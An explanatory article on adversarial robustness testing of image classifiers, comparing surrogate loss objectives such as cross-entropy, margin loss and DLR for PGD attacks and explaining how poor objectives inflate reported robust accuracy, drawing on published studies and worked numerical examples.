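# Choosing a simpler objective for adversarial attacks, and checking that it still measures misclassification

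## What an attack objective is and why attacks use a substitute

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Usually it is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, which a neural network then misclassifies. An adversarial attack is a procedure that looks for such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for the field, lists three reasons to run attacks: to test security (someone may want malware to pass as a harmless file), to learn how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to study the gap between machine and human perception. Whatever the reason, testers use the attack as a measurement, and it can be a poor one. A common fault is in the attack objective, the function that the attack tries to maximize, which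 is rarely what the tester cares about.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier sorts small colour photographs into cats, dogs and frogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network turns this list into three raw scores, called logits. For one photograph of a cat, the logits are 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for frog. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, here cat, which is correct.

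A robustness test needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, what changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. For images, the most common limit is that no colour value may change by more than some amount epsilon, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it is exact, so an experiment can refute a claim of robustness, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Their guiding principle on knowledge is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

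The success criterion defines what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack on the cat photograph succeeds if it finds an altered photograph x′ whose pixel values are all within 8 of the original's and whose dog or frog logit exceeds its cat logit. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as frog. Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and an attack on them must both produce a wrong label and avoid rejection.

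### How the search works

Random trial is a poor way to find such an x′. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker who can see inside the network does better by following gradients. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the workhorse of the field. It repeats one update:

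$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

Here x_t is the altered image after t steps, y is the true label and L is the attack objective. The gradient ∇L gives how fast L changes as each of the 3,072 colour values increases. The sign function replaces each of these rates with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The step size α sets how far each colour value moves. The projection Π_S then moves the result to the nearest point of S, the set of images that the threat model allows.

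Suppose one colour value starts at 120, epsilon is 8 and α is 2. If L keeps rising with that value, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. All 3,072 values move in this way at once. (Despite the name, the attack climbs. It descends only on the negative of L.)

PGD usually starts at a random point of S, and a tester can run it again from other points. Each run is called a restart. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. The loss in those runs was cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class), so the clustering is evidence that PGD maximizes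 cross-entropy well. It doesn't show whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximize.

### Why the error itself cannot steer

The 0-1 error is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it measures the attack's success directly. But using it as L in the update leaves the input unchanged.

Suppose a small nudge to the cat photograph changes its logits from 4.0, 3.0 and 1.0 to 3.9, 3.05 and 1.0. The dog logit is now closer to the cat logit, but the 0-1 error is still 0. The same holds for any small nudge, so the gradient is zero in all 3,072 directions. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started. Restarting from another point doesn't help, because the error is flat there too. The error changes only at the decision boundary, where dog overtakes cat, and it jumps there, so it has no gradient at that point either. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*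 (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) explains that this discontinuity prevents gradient methods from optimizing the classification error.

Other functions do register the nudge. Cross-entropy goes from 0.35 to 0.39. The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, goes from −1.0 to −0.85. Either one tells the search that it is moving the right way long before any label flips. An objective that stands in for the success criterion because it has useful gradients is a surrogate loss. (A surrogate *model* is something else, a stand-in network.)

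Attacks need a substitute objective when they use gradients, but some attacks use only the model's labels. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the decision boundary by proposing steps and rejecting the bad ones. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it needs many more queries to the model.

A well-built attack uses the surrogate to choose each step and the success criterion to check the result. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe this procedure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each step follows the gradient of the surrogate, then a separate line of code evaluates the loss of interest, such as the 0-1 error, and keeps the image if it is an improvement. As long as that check is correct, a bad surrogate can cause the attack to miss real successes but can't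 produce a false one.

### What a failed attack proves

Missing real errors is serious because it inflates the robust accuracy that testers report. In the ideal measure, which Robey (2024) gives in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, an input counts as an error if *any* allowed change to it produces a wrong label. The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed change does so. Computing this exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so papers report the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack, and they call this robust accuracy too. The attack is commonly PGD with a fixed number of steps, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes.

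Suppose the tester has 100 photographs, the classifier labels 95 of them correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 95. The reported robust accuracy is 55%. The 40 failures are certain, because anyone can confirm them by running the classifier on the adversarial images. For the other 55, the tester knows only that this attack found nothing. There may be no adversarial examples to find, or the attack may have missed them because the step size was wrong, the gradients were useless, or the objective led the search in an unhelpful direction. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 55%.

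*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) starts from the observation that a failed attack does not guarantee that there are no adversarial examples within epsilon. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues warn that a loose bound "may give a false sense of security". A lower bound requires a proof. Such proofs exist for some networks, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues described verification as often intractable even for networks of modest size, and a proof covers only the inputs it was applied to.

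Every mistake in the attack therefore makes the defence look better. This matters more when the person running the attack has a stake in the result, and that person is often the one who designed the defence. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 so that testers would have nothing to tune. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when they ran it on more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Objectives don't account for all of that gap. Some of it comes from poor tuning, and some from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are zero or misleading although adversarial examples exist.

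### Two demands that can conflict

A substitute objective must be easy to optimise, so its gradients must be a useful guide over the distance the attack has to move the input. It must also be consistent: a higher value must always mean a stronger attack, so that reaching the global maximum gives a successful attack whenever one exists.

The 0-1 error is perfectly consistent but intractable to optimise. Cross-entropy is smooth, and testers adopted it from training, where it works for a reason that doesn't apply to attacks. Robey and colleagues explain that training minimises a surrogate that is an upper bound on the error (as cross-entropy is, if suitably scaled), so lowering the surrogate forces the error down too. An attacker maximises the surrogate instead, and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the error. The search can maximise the surrogate and still return an image that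 the classifier gets right. They describe the choice between the surrogate and the 0-1 error as one between an "efficient, yet misaligned" approach and a "principled, yet intractable" one.

This conflict is less severe for an ordinary classifier, because the margin loss is positive exactly when the label is wrong and also has gradients, although finding its maximum in a deep network is still hard. The conflict gets worse when a defence changes what counts as a wrong label. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examine a defence that gives every real class a matching dummy class. A network for ten classes then has twenty logits, and if the highest belongs to "dummy cat", the system outputs "cat". Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards "dummy cat".

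The objective of a standard attack is to raise some other logit above the cat logit, and the easiest one to raise is dummy cat. The objective then reaches a high value, but the photograph is still classified as a cat. The attack succeeds only if a class other than those two beats both of them. Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes down the true class and its dummy together. On the CIFAR-10 image set with epsilon at 8/255, the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under their attack. The paper's numbers vary somewhat (a chart for one version of the defence has 56.80% falling to 26.42%), but accuracy drops by about half each time.

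The same chart contains a comparison that better isolates the effect of the objective. An attack that rescaled the logits in the same way but targeted only the true class left 63.10%. Adding the dummy class to the target lowered that to 35.60%. The difference clearly shows that an objective can be easy to optimize and still measure the wrong thing.

### The 2020 study behind the advice

The advice to simplify an attack by changing its objective, and the paired warning about consistency, come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had defined as attacks built after a defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. It reports that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks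 in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. It then examines whether the defences had become robust as a result.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reports the results for all of them. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and code, wrote down where it might be weak, constructed a better loss, chose a way to optimise it, and repeated the process with what they had learned. They also describe the attempts that failed. Using only existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the original claim, and in most cases to that of a baseline model. They contacted the designers of each defence, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The defences were not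 a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but it is good evidence that adaptive evaluations at the time were unreliable.

Above all, the paper recommends keeping attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. It also identifies six recurring themes, and a table shows which defences illustrate each.

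| Theme | What it asks of the attacker | Defences marked, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defence | Include every component where possible, and avoid needless extra loss terms | 7 |
| Target the important parts | Find the one or two components whose failure is enough | 6 |
| Adapt the objective | Pick the objective that makes the attack simpler | 6 |
| Keep the loss consistent | Make sure a higher loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
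| Vary the optimiser | Try other search methods, including ones without gradients | 5 |
| Train on strong attacks | Use a strong adaptive attack when generating training examples | 3 |

Under "adapt the objective", Tramèr and colleagues mention two changes in particular. One is to target a chosen wrong class, or each wrong class in turn, rather than any wrong class. The other is feature matching, which makes the altered input resemble a normal input from another class in the network's internal representation. On consistency, earlier critics had complained of losses that were hard to optimise, but Tramèr and colleagues describe a "deeper issue", a loss that would mislead even an optimiser certain to find its maximum. Four of the six defences marked for a changed objective are also marked for consistency. In those cases, the new objective had to correct what the attack was searching for as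 well as make the search easier.

One of the study's firmest claims is that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language-model agents the papers and code for published defences and asking them to break the defences. The best agent broke 21% of the real research implementations. Another broke 75% of the tidied-up teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. These agents used models from early 2025, so the claim looks less secure now than it would from these percentages alone.

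The thirteen results are now of historical interest, since the defences date from 2018 to 2020 and few people would deploy one today. The working method remains much more useful. The attacker writes down what counts as success, finds the simplest objective that would bring it about, and runs the attack. If the attack fails, the attacker finds out why before concluding that the defence works.

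## Choosing a loss on the classifier's scores

Changing the loss is often the cheapest repair for a failed attack. It takes a line of code and leaves the threat model, the search and the success check as they were. Most gradient attacks on ordinary classifiers compute their loss from the logits, and three formulas dominate. For an input x with true class y, logits z and true-class probability p_y, they are:

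$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

$$\mathrm{Margin}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Margin}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the typical starting point, as Tramèr and colleagues note. Many papers call the margin loss the "CW loss" after Carlini and Wagner (2016), who tested a version of it against six alternatives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) calls PGD with this loss PGDCW. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It divides the margin by the difference between the highest logit, z_(1), and the third-highest, z_(3), so it needs at least three classes.

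For the cat photograph with logits 4.0, 3.0 and 1.0, DLR is −1.0/3.0, or −0.33. The small nudge to 3.9, 3.05 and 1.0 raises it to −0.29, and also raises the other two losses. Any of the three would guide the search on a photograph like this. They differ in how well they guide it when the logits are very large or very small, or when the gradients of different logits conflict.

### How confidence removes the cross-entropy gradient

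The margin loss uses only the highest wrong-class logit. A smoother relative, the soft margin, uses all of them:

$$S = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to the maximum. With K classes, S is at least the margin and at most log(K − 1) above it. For the cat, S is −0.87 and the margin is −1.0.

Cross-entropy is a simple function of S. Taking the factor e^{z_y} out of the sum in the cross-entropy formula leaves

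$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\left(1 + e^{S}\right)$$

and the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \frac{e^{S}}{1 + e^{S}}\,\nabla_x S = (1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x S$$

The last step holds because e^S is the total probability of the wrong classes divided by the probability of the true one. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove this identity in *MMA Training*, a paper about a training method, but it applies equally to attacks. The cross-entropy gradient is the soft-margin gradient multiplied by 1 − p_y, so it always points the same way, but this factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class. For the cat, the factor is 0.295, which does no harm.

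Suppose a more confident model gives an input logits of 20, 2 and 0, where the first class is correct. Multiplying all the model's logits by ten, for every input, does not change the predicted labels, so the original and scaled models have exactly the same adversarial examples.

| | Logits 20, 2, 0 | Logits 200, 20, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 − p_y on the cross-entropy gradient | about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
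| Margin loss | −18 | −180 |
| Margin gradient | ∇z₂ − ∇z₁ | same direction, ten times as long |
| DLR | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Neural networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A factor of 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹ becomes zero in this format, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in, as with the 0-1 error. The margin gradient has no such factor. DLR doesn't change, because the multiplier cancels between its numerator and denominator.

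In exact arithmetic, even the tiny factor would be harmless to the sign-based PGD of the previous section, because the sign function discards the length of the gradient. The trouble comes from rounding, and it starts well before the factor itself reaches zero. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With logits 20, 2 and 0, the computer therefore stores p_y as exactly 1. Croce and Hein write the cross-entropy gradient as

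$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Software that computes it in this form gets zero for the true-class term but keeps the wrong-class terms, which are around 10⁻⁸. The search then raises the wrong-class logits without directly lowering the true-class logit.

If an attack uses the raw gradient, without taking its sign or otherwise fixing the step length, a factor of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ makes each step tens of millions of times shorter than the soft margin would give. The image then barely moves, even if nothing rounds to zero. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by normalising the gradient to unit length in their general form of the update. A comparison between cross-entropy and margin loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows how the attack sets its steps.

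### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a well-known case of a vanishing gradient. Its designers reported that this defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing probabilities. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities on the training images as labels. The defender then runs the second network at temperature 1.

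Training pushes the correct class's probability towards 1 even though the logits are divided by T before the softmax, so the network learns logits about T times larger than usual. Once the defender removes the division, the softmax receives these larger logits directly. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. In most cases the wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero, and so did the gradient.

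Their attack on the logits found adversarial examples for every image tested on the distilled networks, under all three distance measures. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. For a randomly chosen target class, the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST's handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also traced an older attack's failure on the distilled network to its loss rather than its optimiser. The attack used L-BFGS and failed with cross-entropy, but the same optimiser worked with their margin-style objective on the logits. They also describe another repair, dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

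Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large signed step, still failed after the same division by T. They also examined an attack that builds a map of influential pixels directly from the logits. This avoids the softmax, but the attack can still fail because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target class by 10 and the least likely class by 15, the attack won't change that pixel, even though the least likely class doesn't affect the label.

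### Seven objectives and one constant

The same paper contains an early systematic comparison of attack objectives. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen target class t, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The first term keeps the change small, f pushes the classifier's output towards the target t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They tried seven versions of f, each designed to be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t. In the table, F is a probability, Z is a logit, (a)⁺ is the larger of a and 0, and softplus(a) is log(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of (a)⁺. The results are for 1,000 random cases on MNIST, using the version of the attack that keeps pixels in range by a change of variables.

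| | Formula as printed | Random target: success, mean distance | Hardest target: success, mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −loss(F, t) + 1, with cross-entropy as the loss | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 7.76 |
| f₂ | (max F_i − F_t)⁺ | 44%, 3.22 | 18%, 2.93 |
| f₃ | softplus(max F_i − F_t) − log 2 | 44%, 3.47 | 17%, 3.09 |
| f₄ | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 55%, 4.03 | 24%, 3.55 |
| f₅ | −log(2F_t − 2) | 100%, 3.58 | 100%, 6.42 |
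| f₆ | (max Z_i − Z_t)⁺ | 100%, 3.47 | 100%, 6.03 |
| f₇ | softplus(max Z_i − Z_t) − log 2 | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 6.20 |

Each maximum is over the classes other than t. The mean distances cover only successful attacks. The small distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ therefore don't show that these objectives are better, since they succeeded mainly on the easy cases.

The clearest contrast is between f₂ and f₆, which apply the same formula to probabilities and to logits. Attacks on random targets succeeded 44% of the time with probabilities and 100% of the time with logits. If the target class starts with a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by a small amount raises its probability by only about a millionth of that amount. The objective based on probabilities is therefore almost flat at the start, where a useful gradient matters most. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this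 flatness, which explains why an objective built on log F_t can also succeed every time.

Because f is nearly flat around the original image, no single c suits the whole search. To leave the original image, the search needs c times the gradient of f to outweigh the penalty for moving, so a tiny gradient requires a very large c. For f₄, the average constant was about a million. As the image approaches the target class, the gradient grows exponentially while c stays the same. The f term then overwhelms the distance term, and the search follows the direction that reduces f fastest, regardless of how far the image has moved. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million.

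Logits behave much better because the target logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9, so a constant c that works at the start of the attack also works at the end. With f₆, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of bisection to search for the smallest c that succeeded. PGD doesn't require choosing c, because it limits the change to a fixed epsilon and has no distance term to balance.

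Two of the formulas have errors as printed. f₁ gets smaller as the target class becomes less likely, so minimising it moves the search away from the target. Either its sign is wrong or its subscript should refer to a different class. f₅ takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the logarithm is undefined.

In Carlini and Wagner's results, cross-entropy (f₁) needed the largest changes of the four objectives that always succeeded, about 25% larger than f₆ on random targets. Their description of it as the worst-performing objective is too broad, because f₂ and f₃ failed on more than half of the random targets.

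Their explanation for f₁'s weakness, that its gradient is tiny at the start, depends on what f₁ really was. Cross-entropy on the *target* class has a gradient factor of 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start, when the target is unlikely. Cross-entropy on the *correct* class does have a tiny gradient there, but it gives no direction towards a chosen target. Neither correction of the formula explains both the perfect success rate and the reported gradients. The part of the comparison worth relying on is the result for logits against probabilities, which doesn't depend on how f₁ was defined.

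### The scale of the logits

Defensive distillation inflated the logits as a side effect, but other models can have overly large logits too. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with epsilon at 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same attack on the same 1,000 test images. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change the predictions, so the apparent robustness that disappeared had come from the number format.

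Very small logits also cause attacks to fail, as Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. Two of the 19 models they studied, one by Jin and Rinard and another by Pang and colleagues, had logits so close to zero that no prediction reached a probability of 0.51. The softmax then gives all classes similar probabilities, and the loss hardly changes from step to step. On the Jin and Rinard model, an attack with ordinary cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 52.34%. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range before the softmax lowered it to 18.29%.

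Rounding can't explain this second kind of failure, because small logits give no vanishing factor. The soft margin suggests another cause. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_{j \neq y} q_j\,\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$$

where q_j is class j's share of the total wrong-class probability. For the cat photograph, dog has a share of 0.88 and frog 0.12. If every logit is ten times larger, dog's share is almost exactly 1, and cross-entropy follows the same direction as the margin loss. With logits ten times smaller, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and the search tries to raise dog and frog almost equally. On a ten-class problem it would spread its effort over nine classes when one would do. The scale of the logits thus affects the direction of the cross-entropy gradient as well as its length.

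So no single multiplier suits every model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. It tests GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues multiplied the logits by ten before computing cross-entropy, and compared the results with the published figures for 20-step PGD.

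| Training method | Robust accuracy, published | Robust accuracy, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The multiplier strengthened the attack on GAIRAT by about ten points and badly weakened it on the other two. GAIRAT's lowest measured accuracy is below the lowest for either of the others, although it looked like the most robust of the three before rescaling. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to restored gradients. The sharper focus on the leading wrong class may also have contributed, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They had to search over values from 0.01 to 100 to find the multiplier, and DLR makes this kind of tuning unnecessary.

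### How much the choice of loss matters

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained to resist attacks that limit the change to each colour value. They used Auto-PGD, their version of PGD, which starts with steps of twice epsilon and halves them when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best gave 54.84% with cross-entropy. On these models, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing the step rule lowered it by less than one.

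The gains are uneven across models, which the averages don't show. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model, and never more than 5 points better. On models trained for a limit on Euclidean distance instead, the three losses gave nearly the same results. Schwinn and colleagues also used Auto-PGD, and their results for individual models show where the large differences arise.

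| Model | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | very large | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Jin and Rinard | near zero | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% |
| Pang and colleagues | near zero | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% |
| Carmon and colleagues | ordinary | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ordinary | 51.77% | 52.27% | 53.09% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would report 19% robust accuracy for the first model, which has essentially none. On the last model, cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses. The margin loss gave the lowest accuracy on twelve of the 19 models, cross-entropy on four, and DLR on three, including those by Mustafa and colleagues and by Jin and Rinard.

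Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) found a similar pattern in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which tested 25 models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. With plain PGD and no restarts, the margin loss was strongest on 22 models and cross-entropy on two, with one tie. DLR was never the best, though it was usually within a point of the margin loss. Its advantage in Croce and Hein's averages therefore seems to come from a minority of models on which the other losses fail. DLR is still worth using on a new defence, because the tester doesn't yet know whether the other losses will fail there.

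DLR's formula allows it to rise without the image getting closer to misclassification. Suppose the frog logit falls from 1.0 to −2.0 while cat and dog stay at 4.0 and 3.0. DLR rises from −0.33 to −0.17, although the photograph is no closer to being labelled a dog. Part of the DLR gradient goes towards widening the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. DLR is still positive only when the label is wrong, so misclassified images always score higher than correctly classified ones.

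Schwinn and colleagues proposed another loss, called Jitter. It rescales the logits to a fixed range, measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and the correct answer, and adds random noise so that the search tries more classes. It gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 models. The margin was 13.8 points on the Jin and Rinard model, but the median margin was only about half a point. Jitter also adds two settings, one for the scale and one for the noise.

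### When half of the margin misleads

The margin loss is the difference between two logits, so its gradient is the sum of a term that raises the logit of the leading wrong class and a term that lowers the logit of the true class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that one term can be much larger than the other and push the search in the wrong direction.

They illustrate this with a single input value that starts at 0 and can move anywhere from −2 to 2. In a version with invented slopes, increasing the input by one unit near 0 lowers the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The margin therefore rises by 2, so PGD increases the input until it reaches +2. The label is still correct there because both logits have fallen together. The only errors are near −2. Maximizing the wrong logit alone would have led PGD there, since that logit rises as the input decreases,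 but the true logit's larger slope determined the direction of the first step.

In a real network, the same conflict can occur in thousands of pixels at once. Ma and colleagues tested for it by running PGD on each half of the margin separately. On a standard adversarially trained network, either half was a weaker objective than the full margin. But on four other defences, raising the wrong logit alone caused more images to be misclassified than the full margin loss did.

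Their remedy, margin decomposition, uses 100 steps in two stages. For the first 20 steps, the attack follows just one half of the margin, alternating between the halves from one restart to the next. The remaining 80 steps use the complete margin loss. The early stage moves the image away from the region where one half dominates, and the later stage pursues an actual error. These are the results on the same four defences, with epsilon at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

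| Defence | Cross-entropy PGD | Margin loss | DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss does not strengthen the attack here, so vanishing gradients are not the main problem. On the standard adversarially trained network, margin decomposition lowered accuracy only slightly, from 45.32% under cross-entropy PGD to 44.70%. All four defences look far more robust than standard adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but under margin decomposition three are clearly less robust and adversarial interpolation is about equal to it.

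Ma and colleagues trace part of the effect to label smoothing, a training technique that gives each wrong class a small equal share of the target probability. This pushes the wrong-class logits toward the same value, which makes their gradients small, so the true-class term of the margin dominates. To test this, they trained networks with and without label smoothing and found that it made PGD overestimate robustness without making the networks harder to attack. On an undefended network, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0%. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell from 44.70% to 44.54%.

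They also define a gradient imbalance ratio. It considers only the pixels where the gradients of the two halves have opposite signs, adds up the gradient separately over the pixels where each half is stronger, and divides the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason for suspicion, but it can't replace running the attack. The defence MART had a higher ratio than another defence, called sensible adversarial training, yet was over 11 points more robust under margin decomposition.

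The benefit of margin decomposition depends on which attacks the tester already runs. Compared with the best single untargeted attack, it lowered accuracy by more than 2 additional points on 6 of 17 defences. When both attacks targeted each wrong class in turn, its advantage over DLR was at most 1.5 points, and an ensemble built around it beat AutoAttack by no more than 0.4 points. It is most useful as a check that takes little compute on a defence that uses label smoothing or something similar.

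The maximum in the margin formula causes a different problem. Ding and colleagues found that the gradient was unstable during training, because it jumps whenever a different wrong class gets the highest logit. They used cross-entropy instead, partly for that reason. Training lowers the loss, which drives the logits of rival classes together, so the highest-scoring wrong class keeps changing. An attack raises the loss, so it tends to pull one wrong class ahead and stay with it. The risk in an attack is therefore that it settles early on a class that is harder to reach than another. If dog starts at 3.00 and frog at 2.95, the margin loss leaves out frog's logit, even if frog would be easier to reach. Attacking each class separately removes that risk but requires more runs.

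### Using more than one loss

Since each loss fails on different models, a tester can use several in one run. Antoniou and colleagues divide PGD's steps into equal stages and change the loss at each boundary, starting each stage where the last one finished. They used 100 steps from the unaltered image, with no restarts and a fixed step size, so that only the loss differed between runs.

With the same total number of steps, cross-entropy followed by DLR was stronger than either of its losses alone on all 25 models, and so was cross-entropy followed by the margin loss. On the Engstrom model for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 52.24% with cross-entropy alone, 53.55% with DLR alone, and 50.22% with the two in sequence. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet, compared with the better of those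 two losses alone.

Combining the margin loss with DLR barely helped. The two formulas are so similar that, on most models, they lead the search to the same points. Using all three losses was hardly better than using two, and sometimes slightly worse, presumably because each had only a third of the steps. It is more useful to pair cross-entropy, which draws on all the wrong classes, with a loss that focuses on the highest-scoring wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching between losses makes the search visit more distant points, which fits their measurements but doesn't explain why those points are better.

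They also compared their three-loss attack with margin decomposition on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, giving both the same step schedule and 100 steps. The three-loss attack was stronger on 13 models and weaker on two, and the gap was always under half a point. The choice between two well-designed objectives therefore matters very little on models of this kind. The large errors, of 10 or 20 points or more, come from relying on one loss when the model's logits or gradients make it fail. A tester with a fixed budget can guard against most of these errors by splitting the steps between cross-entropy and DLR, and by checking the size of the logits and the share of zero gradients before trusting a high robustness score.

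## Splitting an untargeted attack into targeted ones

A search that follows the margin loss can settle on dog when only frog is within reach, and the attack then fails on a photograph that does have an adversarial example. Gowal and colleagues remove this risk by giving each wrong class its own run. Their attack, MultiTargeted, replaces the single untargeted objective with one objective for each wrong class t:

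$$L_t(x,y) = z_t - z_y$$

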